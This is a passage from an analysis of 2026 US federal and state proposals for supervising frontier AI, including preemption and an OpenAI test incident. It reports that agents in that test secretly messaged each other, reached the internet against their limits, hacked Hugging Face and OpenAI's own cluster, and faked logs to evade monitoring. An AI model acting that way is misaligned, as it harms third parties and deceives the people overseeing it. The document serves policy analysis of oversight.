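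A kill switch depends on someone noticing the danger. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had gotten onto the internet, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. During that time, DHS would have had no reason to issue an order. Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, a kill switch also cannot reach copies of the model on other people's computers.

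The bill could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Commerce Secretary impose such emergency restrictions. If Congress passed both as introduced, a company that received a shutdown order from DHS could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

### The Senate draft: a duty of care and a power to block

Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

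The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty does not list particular safeguards. In other areas of law, a court or agency decides afterward whether a company took reasonable precautions, often by comparing it with its competitors. This lets the standard rise as safety methods improve, but developers cannot be sure beforehand that they have done enough. Because the duty is to pursue a goal rather than achieve it, a developer that tried hard to keep its model under control and failed might not have broken the law.

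The bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, and the Reuters report named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with such models. A rule based on capabilities could cover a dangerous model below the 10^26 threshold, but someone has to measure the model's capabilities first.

The senators disagreed over who should do the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. On September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to require binding government standards and independent audits. A duty of care alone would not meet these demands, because each company would choose its own safeguards unless an agency could define what the duty required.

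By mid-September, the senators had not released a text or settled how much power the government would have. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the subject before the August recess to focus on child safety. He said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so it is unclear whether the final bill would let the government block a model because it might escape its developer's control.

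### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. Most of the other proposals would supervise the development of more capable models. This bill would stop it, in the following order:

1. Congress permanently bans superintelligence and pauses the development of other advanced AI.
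2. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence opens, with a board of outside experts to advise it. The department writes safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models.
3. The pause ends. From then on, an advanced system needs federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026).
4. The department monitors frontier systems throughout their development and use. It supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

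Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

The pause has no fixed length, so how long it lasted would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the department without a secretary or never finishing the rules, while one who disliked the pause could end it quickly with weak rules. The president could presumably fire the secretary at will, like other cabinet members, so the department would lack the independence that Representative Khanna wants for his commission. Even if everyone cooperated, a new department would probably need a year or more to hire experts and complete its first rules.

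#### Is a current model superintelligent under the bill?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as an AI system that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

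OpenAI's Astra is a good test case because it was released on the day the sponsors announced the bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Nobody has shown that Astra could disempower humanity, so it probably doesn't meet that part of the definition. Whether it matches human performance depends on which humans count:

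- **An average adult.** Astra almost certainly qualifies. It can write programs, translate between dozens of languages and solve university mathematics problems, and few adults can do all three.
- **A typical professional in each field.** Astra very likely qualifies, because the definition asks for a broad range of tasks and not for all of them. If Brockman is right about the model, it is hard to see how it could fail.
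- **The best expert in each field.** This is less clear. Astra may match the best programmers but not, for example, the best novelists, and a court would have to decide how many fields make a broad range.

The summary doesn't specify which comparison applies. Under its definition, a system can also count as superintelligent without acting on its own or escaping anyone's control. On a natural reading, then, Astra would be illegal from the day the ban took effect, and the department would supervise its destruction. The same would be true of many other models, since a system only has to match people to be covered. Fortune describes a somewhat narrower ban, on systems that "exceed" human cognitive ability, but Astra also exceeds most people at many tasks.

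In a post that Axios quoted, Sanders himself described superintelligence much more narrowly, as a mind "smarter than any human" and capable of "operating independently beyond our control". Astra probably does not fit that description as long as OpenAI can switch it off.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is so broad that it may cover today's best models. If it does, the department's review procedure could approve only weaker models, and the temporary pause would in effect be permanent for the best ones.

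#### The charge that the ban is too broad

The bill would ban more than superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes a provision on "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six the bill lists. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

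Reason objects that this would ban systems for what they might do instead of for harm they have done. It also points out that the sponsors attributed both abilities to today's models in their press release. The evidence for the research ability is fairly strong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

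The criminal penalties make the vagueness a more serious problem because they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is usually reckless in law if they consciously ignore a substantial risk, so the penalties could apply to an engineer who trained a coding model and suspected that it might speed up AI research. Courts can strike down a criminal law that does not clearly define what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" seems vulnerable to such a challenge.

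The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill even though he wants an AI agency and called for one before the Senate in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to a permanent, unilateral ban but accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people better understand how to regulate and control AI.

The sponsors' main defense of a ban that reaches existing models is that those models are already the problem. Sanders argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it, so society should not let them make it more advanced. In the announcement, the sponsors also say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to pause or stop development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. They argue that the bill would hold the companies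 to those promises.

They can also partly answer concerns about destroying models and about foreign competition. The department could supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, so a model that could hack computers might be kept in a safer form. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But American companies would have to stop at once, while foreign ones could continue until their governments agreed to a ban.

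The critics seem right about the wording, whatever one thinks of the aim. If the sponsors want to ban existing models, they could say so and let Congress vote. If they want to ban only systems that people cannot control, they could use the better definition of superintelligence in S. 2938, which requires a system to work independently for long periods, match people in most fields and potentially be able to alter itself in ways that evade human control. It would be much less clear whether Astra meets that definition.

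Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that it might attract some Republican support. It would need careful drafting, because the September bill mentions the term once without defining it, and almost every leading developer now uses AI to help write the code for its next model.

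### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it covers | What triggers action | Approval before release? | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST | AI agents | Nothing, since the guidelines are voluntary | No | None | House bill, September 2026 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | FTC | Foundation models | A failure to disclose | No | Existing FTC remedies only | House bill, March 2026 |
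| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford bill | FTC | Certain AI companies | A failure to disclose | No | Not reported | Announced September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Models above 10^26 operations | Development of a covered model | No, but the developer must take part in testing | At least $1 million a day | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
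| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | Generally, systems using over $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million from them | Risk of catastrophic harm | No | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | House bill, July 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Undecided | Models with the most advanced capabilities | A finding that a model is unsafe | The government could block a release | Not reported | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
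| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of AI | Advanced AI, superintelligence and its "precursors" | Development itself | Yes, once the pause ends | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced September 2026 |

Approval before release would not have prevented the OpenAI hack, because the models were in a test environment when they escaped. The Sanders and Casar bill addresses this most directly because it covers development and internal use. The Kill Switch Act could also cover a model that a company uses only in-house, but perhaps not if the company is a new laboratory with no revenue from its systems. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department request material on an unreleased model, but its ban on noncompliant developers applies only to releases. The reported power in the Senate draft covers only release, so a developer might still use a blocked model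 for its own research.

### Consumers and workers

The disclosure bills focus the most on consumers. Lawler, who supports the House version, argued that Americans deserve to know how companies build these systems and what data they use. The disclosures could also help outside researchers look for catastrophic risks, so these bills are hard to classify as covering only AI in use or only AI in development.

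S. 2938 lists civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" among the things advanced AI puts at risk. The Energy Department could therefore examine whether a model was likely to displace many workers. But it would be evaluating models, so it could not help a job applicant whom an employer's scoring tool had wrongly rejected.

Like the 2024 bill, the Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft concentrate on catastrophes and leave consumer and employment harms to other laws. The Department of AI would have a broad duty to protect the public from the dangers of AI, which a future secretary might read to include unfair hiring or manipulative chatbots. But the tasks Sanders and Casar list for it all concern dangerous capabilities, and none involves handling complaints from consumers or workers. The 2023 framework was unusual in covering frontier models, facial recognition and protections for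 children in one plan.

### Plans for the next Congress

None of these bills seemed likely to pass before they expire with the current Congress. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September that the House would not act on AI before the election, and President Trump dismissed the urgency of regulating it. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both chambers.

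Some Democrats had begun preparing for the new Congress. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The draft would give courts a larger role in AI oversight without creating a new agency. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act. Their outline and Cantwell's framework would have to become bills before they could create an oversight body.

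Congress may first have to decide which of its committees should write the law. The Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy Departments each have a claim to the work under one of these proposals, and different committees oversee those departments. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House, and the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported a similar Senate proposal on November 20. A select committee could combine the rival bills, but it might spend its first months hiring staff and holding hearings on questions other committees have already studied.

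## Whether a federal regulator should replace state oversight or add to it

If Congress creates a federal AI supervisor, it must also decide what happens to the state laws that already bind the same companies. It can set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. Or it can set a ceiling, which displaces state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones.

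Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an escaped model, and one state gives them 24. If the federal law sets a floor, a developer in that state must still report within 24 hours. If it sets a ceiling, the state cannot enforce its deadline and the developer has 72 hours. Even a floor displaces some state law, because federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both.

### What the federal texts would displace

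In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on nearly all state laws written specifically for AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) writes that the moratorium would have replaced these laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then demanded "one Federal Standard" and signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relies on pressuring states. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with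 burdensome AI laws.

The order called for a bill to override state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

The interstate commerce argument against state oversight is weaker than it may look. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers the ban affected were in other states. If California can set conditions for pork sold there, it can probably require safety documents from companies that sell AI models there.

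The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, which the legislature has since replaced. The order did not stop other states from passing AI laws. In June 2026, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to.

Republicans in Washington differ on the kind of preemption they want. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would instead set a minimum federal standard and override only the state laws that conflict with it, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

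#### The June draft

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant a developer's work on a model before deployment, from choosing training objectives to deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on the use of AI.

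Representative Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could override all three.

Bullock expected the clause to reach much further. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to work out its meaning, and he thought they would look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court found that federal law overrode a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a law addressed to companies that run chatbots might count as regulating development if they could comply only by retraining the model.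 Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Texas's 2025 AI act and Colorado's rewritten law, and might override many states' child safety rules for chatbots.

#### Section 9 of the July bill

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- disclosures about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
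- outside audits or verification of that work, including any approval a developer must obtain before releasing a model;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

The section preserves generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors, and states' own use of AI. This removes most of the doubt about Connecticut's companion chatbot rules. But the section has no end date, whereas the June clause would have expired after three years.

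The bill does not define "new". If the word means obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not amend it to cover hacks like OpenAI's. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, much of SB 53 might remain in force because it duplicates federal obligations. The Office of Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which suggests the sponsors want to displace existing rules too. Courts would probably have to decide what "new" means, and they may give a sponsor's summary little weight.

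Section 9 also protects developers more clearly from state paperwork than from state safety standards. It would stop a state from requiring a developer to publish its safety tests, but a state ban on releasing models that give expert-level help with biological weapons does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and might win.

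Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. If the final text lets states keep stronger rules, the federal standard will become a minimum instead of a maximum. The wording will matter because someone will have to decide whether a state rule is "stronger" when, for example, it sets a shorter deadline but defines an incident more narrowly.

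### Four state laws under each approach

The table assumes that "new" in the July bill does not protect existing laws, since that is what the sponsors' summary suggests.

| State law | December 2025 order | June draft | July bill | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's employment rules | In force unless a court strikes them down | Employers' duties probably survive; software developers' duty uncertain | Survive | Survive |
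| Connecticut's frontier whistleblower section | In force unless a court strikes it down | Uncertain | Probably survives | Survives |
| California's SB 53 | In force unless a court strikes it down | Mostly suspended for three years; employee protections uncertain | Disclosure and incident rules probably displaced; employee protections probably survive | Survives where it is at least as strict |
| An attorney general's general consumer powers | In force | Survive | Survive | Survive |

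Connecticut's employment rules mostly bind employers, so even the June draft would probably not override them. A possible exception is the duty of a hiring tool's developer to give employers information for their notices. Bullock thinks the draft would override Colorado's law on automated decisions, which suggests it could override this duty too. The July bill would not, because it covers only catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

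The whistleblower section is harder to classify. It governs how a developer treats employees rather than how it builds a model, so it may not count as "development" under the June draft. But Trahan's office included whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. Without the state rule, employees who reported a dangerous model might have had no protection, because the draft covered only reports of federal law violations and a dangerous model may not involve one.

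The July bill does not list whistleblower rules among its three subjects and contains none of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized this omission. If the bill passed, state protections would therefore matter more, and Connecticut's section would remain one of the few legal protections for an employee who reported a catastrophic risk.

An attorney general could use general consumer law under any of these texts, for example against a developer that lied to customers about a model's safety. But these powers are a poor substitute for SB 53, because the attorney general has to find out about the problem first, and California has had trouble getting information from OpenAI even with subpoenas.

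### The case for one national standard

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so one state's rule can in practice bind the whole country, including people who cannot vote in that state. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the bill, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also favors uniform standards over a patchwork, according to Obernolte's office.

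For frontier models, however, this patchwork is three nearly identical state laws. Where their deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest one and send the same report to all three states. State rules differ far more on hiring, chatbots and privacy, and the July bill would leave those differences in place.

State rules could conflict. For example, one state might require a developer to publish the details of a jailbreak while another prohibits it for security reasons. But a federal floor would also let federal law settle such a conflict, without displacing state rules that don't conflict.

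The argument from expertise is stronger. Bullock thinks the federal government will have to handle the most serious AI risks, possibly within two years, because only it has the resources and the constitutional authority. Since it cannot build a capable regulator in a few months, it should start now. He also points to weaknesses that states may be unable to fix:

- Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency could set a minimum standard.
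- Auditors in Illinois may compete to be the least demanding, and Bullock doubts that the state has the capacity to design and run a better system for out-of-state technology companies.

He does not assume the Commerce Department would do the job well, noting that Secretary Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. But he argues that even a weak start would give a later, more worried administration legal powers it could use immediately.

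This is a good argument for creating a federal regulator, but not for stopping states from regulating. Federal inspectors would learn just as much about frontier models if California kept receiving incident reports. The better argument for preemption is political. Obernolte tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that overrode state laws, and Trahan accepted preemption in return for federal oversight, so there might be no bill without that trade.

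### The case for keeping state authority

Congress may never create an AI regulator, which is a strong objection to a moratorium that would remove state rules before Congress has replaced them. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal duties in the same law that removes state rules.

The more serious worry is that Congress may act once and not again for many years. Bullock wrote that the June draft could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework" while models kept improving. He worried less about the state laws it would override than about those it would keep states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He therefore judged the draft "net-negative", even though he considered its federal framework the best anyone had proposed.

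An expiry date partly answers this objection because it forces Congress to revisit the subject. But the June draft would also have ended the federal center's powers after three years. If Congress had not renewed them, states would have had to restart programs they might have closed in the meantime. The July bill avoids this by making both the federal duties and the preemption permanent, but that makes Bullock's worry about a frozen framework more serious within the bill's three subjects.

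The July bill's preemption is much closer in breadth to what he wanted. He had written that exchanging state rules on catastrophic risk for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". The advocacy group Public Knowledge now backs the bill because of its narrower preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

States also tend to act before Congress. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, so Congress would have had fewer state rules to draw on if it had blocked state laws in 2025. But copying also spreads mistakes. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which turned out not to cover the OpenAI hack.

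On September 16, 2026, a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals asked the Senate to make federal standards a floor that states could exceed. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law. Public Knowledge, which supported the July bill, also signed, so some supporters of that bill would still prefer a floor. Some Republican governors also oppose preemption. Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas defended the states' role in consumer protection, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

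Another concern is that a federal office might do very little, for example if Congress gave it no money. The July bill partly addresses this. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports, and they could sue for the bill's daily fines, which could soon exceed the penalty that SB 53 allows.

But this remedy depends on the federal officials it is meant to back up. States would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, with no deadline, so they could be left waiting if the office did nothing. If the US attorney general sued a developer, a state could not bring or continue its own case over the same violations while the federal one was pending, even if the state's case was stronger. States would also enforce only the federal rules, however lenient those were.

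### The gap after enactment

The July bill contains no delay for preemption, so state rules in the three subjects would become unenforceable as soon as it became law. Many of the federal duties would start later. If Congress enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, the schedule would be as follows:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Preemption; transparency reports for new models; reports to law enforcement of imminent danger; the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers |
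| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the federal channel for incident reports and for the main regulations |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers' duties to follow a published framework, hire an auditor and register |

Suppose that on June 1, 2027 an unreleased model escapes and injures a hospital patient, and its developer finds out the same day. Under the state laws, the developer would have to report this to New York and Illinois by June 4 and to California by June 16. Under the July bill, the states could no longer require a report. The developer would have to report to the under secretary instead, but the channel for doing so might not exist yet. It would have to tell law enforcement if the danger was still imminent, but otherwise it might not have to tell any government.

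From the first day, the Commerce Secretary could order the developer to suspend the model, but might not know there was a reason to.

The gap for safety frameworks would last a year, from March 2027 to March 2028. During that time, no state could penalize a large developer for breaking its own published promises, and the federal duty to keep them would not yet apply. Most developers would probably leave their frameworks in place, since several had published one before any law required it. But a company under pressure to release a model could drop an inconvenient test without breaking state or federal law. It might also argue that California could no longer sue over promises broken before March 2027, because the bill stops states from enforcing these rules as well as adopting them.

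The gap could last longer if the federal office missed its deadlines. The framework duty would start on March 1, 2028 even if the regulations were late, but incident reporting could not start until the reporting channel was ready. The bill does not restore any state rule in the meantime.

Congress could avoid a period with no rule in force by letting each state rule lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect. California and New York already do something similar for incident reports, where a federal rule can replace the state's only if the state has accepted it. The drawback for most developers would be another year of following rules that already apply to them.

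## Does the state focus on consumers and workers leave frontier risks unaddressed?

Whatever Congress does about the state frontier laws, most state AI bodies will continue to deal with chatbots, hiring software and other uses of AI. It is easy to conclude that nobody is watching the most dangerous models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most state AI bodies have mandates over harms from the use of AI on consumers and workers.
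2. Those mandates do not reach dangers that arise while a developer trains, tests or internally uses a model.
3. No other body with adequate power covers those dangers.
4. So the dangers go unaddressed.

The answer largely depends on what counts as adequate oversight. An official who can sue four months after an accident may win compensation for the victims but cannot prevent the accident. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a good test of the argument because the danger arose entirely within a developer's own research.

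### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company meant the AI agents in the test to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that was "never intended for public release", OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its first disclosure.

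Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- Late May: An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
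- July 5: After an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing.
- July 8: The agents got back online.
- July 11 and 12: They broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- July 19 and 20: A new alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the connection with Hugging Face.
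- July 21: OpenAI disclosed its role.

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. No injuries were reported, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected, though the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of its training, which no government had ordered it to do.

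### Do most state bodies deal with consumers and workers?

The state focus on consumers and workers does leave frontier risks unaddressed. None of the councils and offices in Utah, Texas, Vermont and Washington has frontier risk in its mandate, and Connecticut's working group may study the subject but doesn't have to. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Their examples of what such laws cover included rent-setting software, disclosures to consumers and automated decisions, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

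A handful of companies build frontier models, and most of them have their headquarters in California, so one capable office in Sacramento could oversee them without every other state needing its own inspector. The gap in oversight is therefore smaller than it looks from a count of state bodies, and it would matter little that Vermont's council works on the state's own software.

California lacks stronger oversight because of a veto, not because of an interest in consumers. The legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and Governor Newsom vetoed it. One of the eight, Ro Khanna, now wants an independent federal commission. He told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition, because he thinks the federal government is better placed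 to regulate AI.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 1047, believes it would have covered the July hack. He is not a neutral judge, but the bill would at least have given outside auditors a right of access. The obstacle was opposition to strict frontier rules, which a state would still face if it dropped its hiring rules.

### Do state mandates stop at the laboratory door?

Connecticut's rules on chatbots and hiring software clearly do not cover laboratory tests, because an AI agent that escapes from a test has not rejected a job applicant or deceived a customer. But the state's whistleblower section does apply to models in development, as do some much older laws that bind every business.

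The whistleblower section took effect in October 2026, too late for the July incident, and it might not have helped even if it had been in force. California already required OpenAI to have an internal channel for reporting warning signs, but the leaders handling the July 5 investigation still did not learn in time about signs that one team at the company had noticed.

Whistleblower laws help employees who recognize a danger but fear punishment for reporting it. OpenAI's account describes a more ordinary failure, in which people saw parts of the problem but did not understand how serious it was. A report through the internal reporting channel would also have gone to the company's officers and directors, not to the state.

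General law is a better objection to the claim that state mandates don't cover what happens inside AI labs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI targets the testing itself, which it alleges was unsafe. The suit also accuses the company of misleading the public, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

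A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. A court can order whoever causes one to stop. An attorney general therefore has some power over training and testing even without an AI law.

Using this power is slow, though. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Santa Clara County's nuisance case against lead paint makers began in 2000 and settled in 2019. Such claims can also fail. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

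An attorney general also has to learn of the problem, usually from a victim's complaint. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and went public. But from July 13 to 19 the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. If they had done only that, no outsider would have had anything to report. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, the internal breach is at least as alarming as the one at Hugging Face.

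So the second premise is too strong. State law can apply to dangerous testing, but mainly after the testing has hurt or misled someone outside the company.

### Does anyone else have adequate power?

Of the three laws, only California's frontier law was in force. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

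The exclusion looks narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. METR's investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which seems a clear case of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The incident would then have been reportable if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to rule out given OpenAI's own phrase "warning shot".

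METR published its findings on August 26, 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs. The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

Developers also send California summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, through the cybersecurity center described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A summary from spring 2026 could have mentioned the research model only if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from using it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot find out whether any of them mentioned it.

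Federal voluntary testing did not fill the gap, because CAISI's agreements cover testing models around the time of their release, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. The model, which OpenAI later described as even more capable than GPT-5.6, was getting around its controls while officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26, and its own monitoring tool raised the alert about the agents the next day. The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, the same day the agents got back online.

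According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company spoke to law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. But OpenAI could not have told them about its role in the hack before July 20, because it didn't know.

*Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) describes a letter in which 15 Republican attorneys general say that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own technology was responsible for the hack. The FBI can investigate a hack without any AI law, but it could be hard to find a person to charge, because the federal hacking statute mainly punishes people who break into computers on purpose and no one at OpenAI told the AI agents to attack another company.

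The Commerce Department's export powers would not have fit well either. An order like the one in June could have barred foreign nationals, including those on OpenAI's staff, from using the research model, but American employees could have kept the test running.

The table applies the same three questions to each kind of body under the law in force in July 2026.

| Body | Did OpenAI have to tell it? | Could it investigate? | Could it order a stop? |
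|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory bodies, such as Texas's council | No | No | No |
| Utah's AI office | No | Only companies in its sandbox | Only by ending a sandbox agreement |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No, in the state's view | No | No |
| New York and Illinois frontier offices | No, since their laws start in 2027 | No | No |
| State attorneys general | No | Yes, under general law | Only through a court |
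| CAISI | No | Only with OpenAI's agreement | No |
| Commerce Department, under export law | No | Only possible export violations | Partly, by barring foreign nationals |
| FBI | No | Yes, as a possible crime | Only through a court |

The third premise therefore holds for warnings and quick action, but not for investigations after the fact. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI stopped the test.

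### Would the proposed laws have done better?

| Proposal | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Could officials investigate? | Could they order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably, within 72 hours | Mostly by reading reports from the company and its verifiers | Yes, if catastrophe was an imminent risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably | OpenAI would have had to preserve evidence | Yes |
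| S. 2938 (Energy Department testing) | No, but it must hand over material on request | Yes, by testing the model | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Not reported | Not reported | Only a release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not reported | Yes, by monitoring development | Yes |

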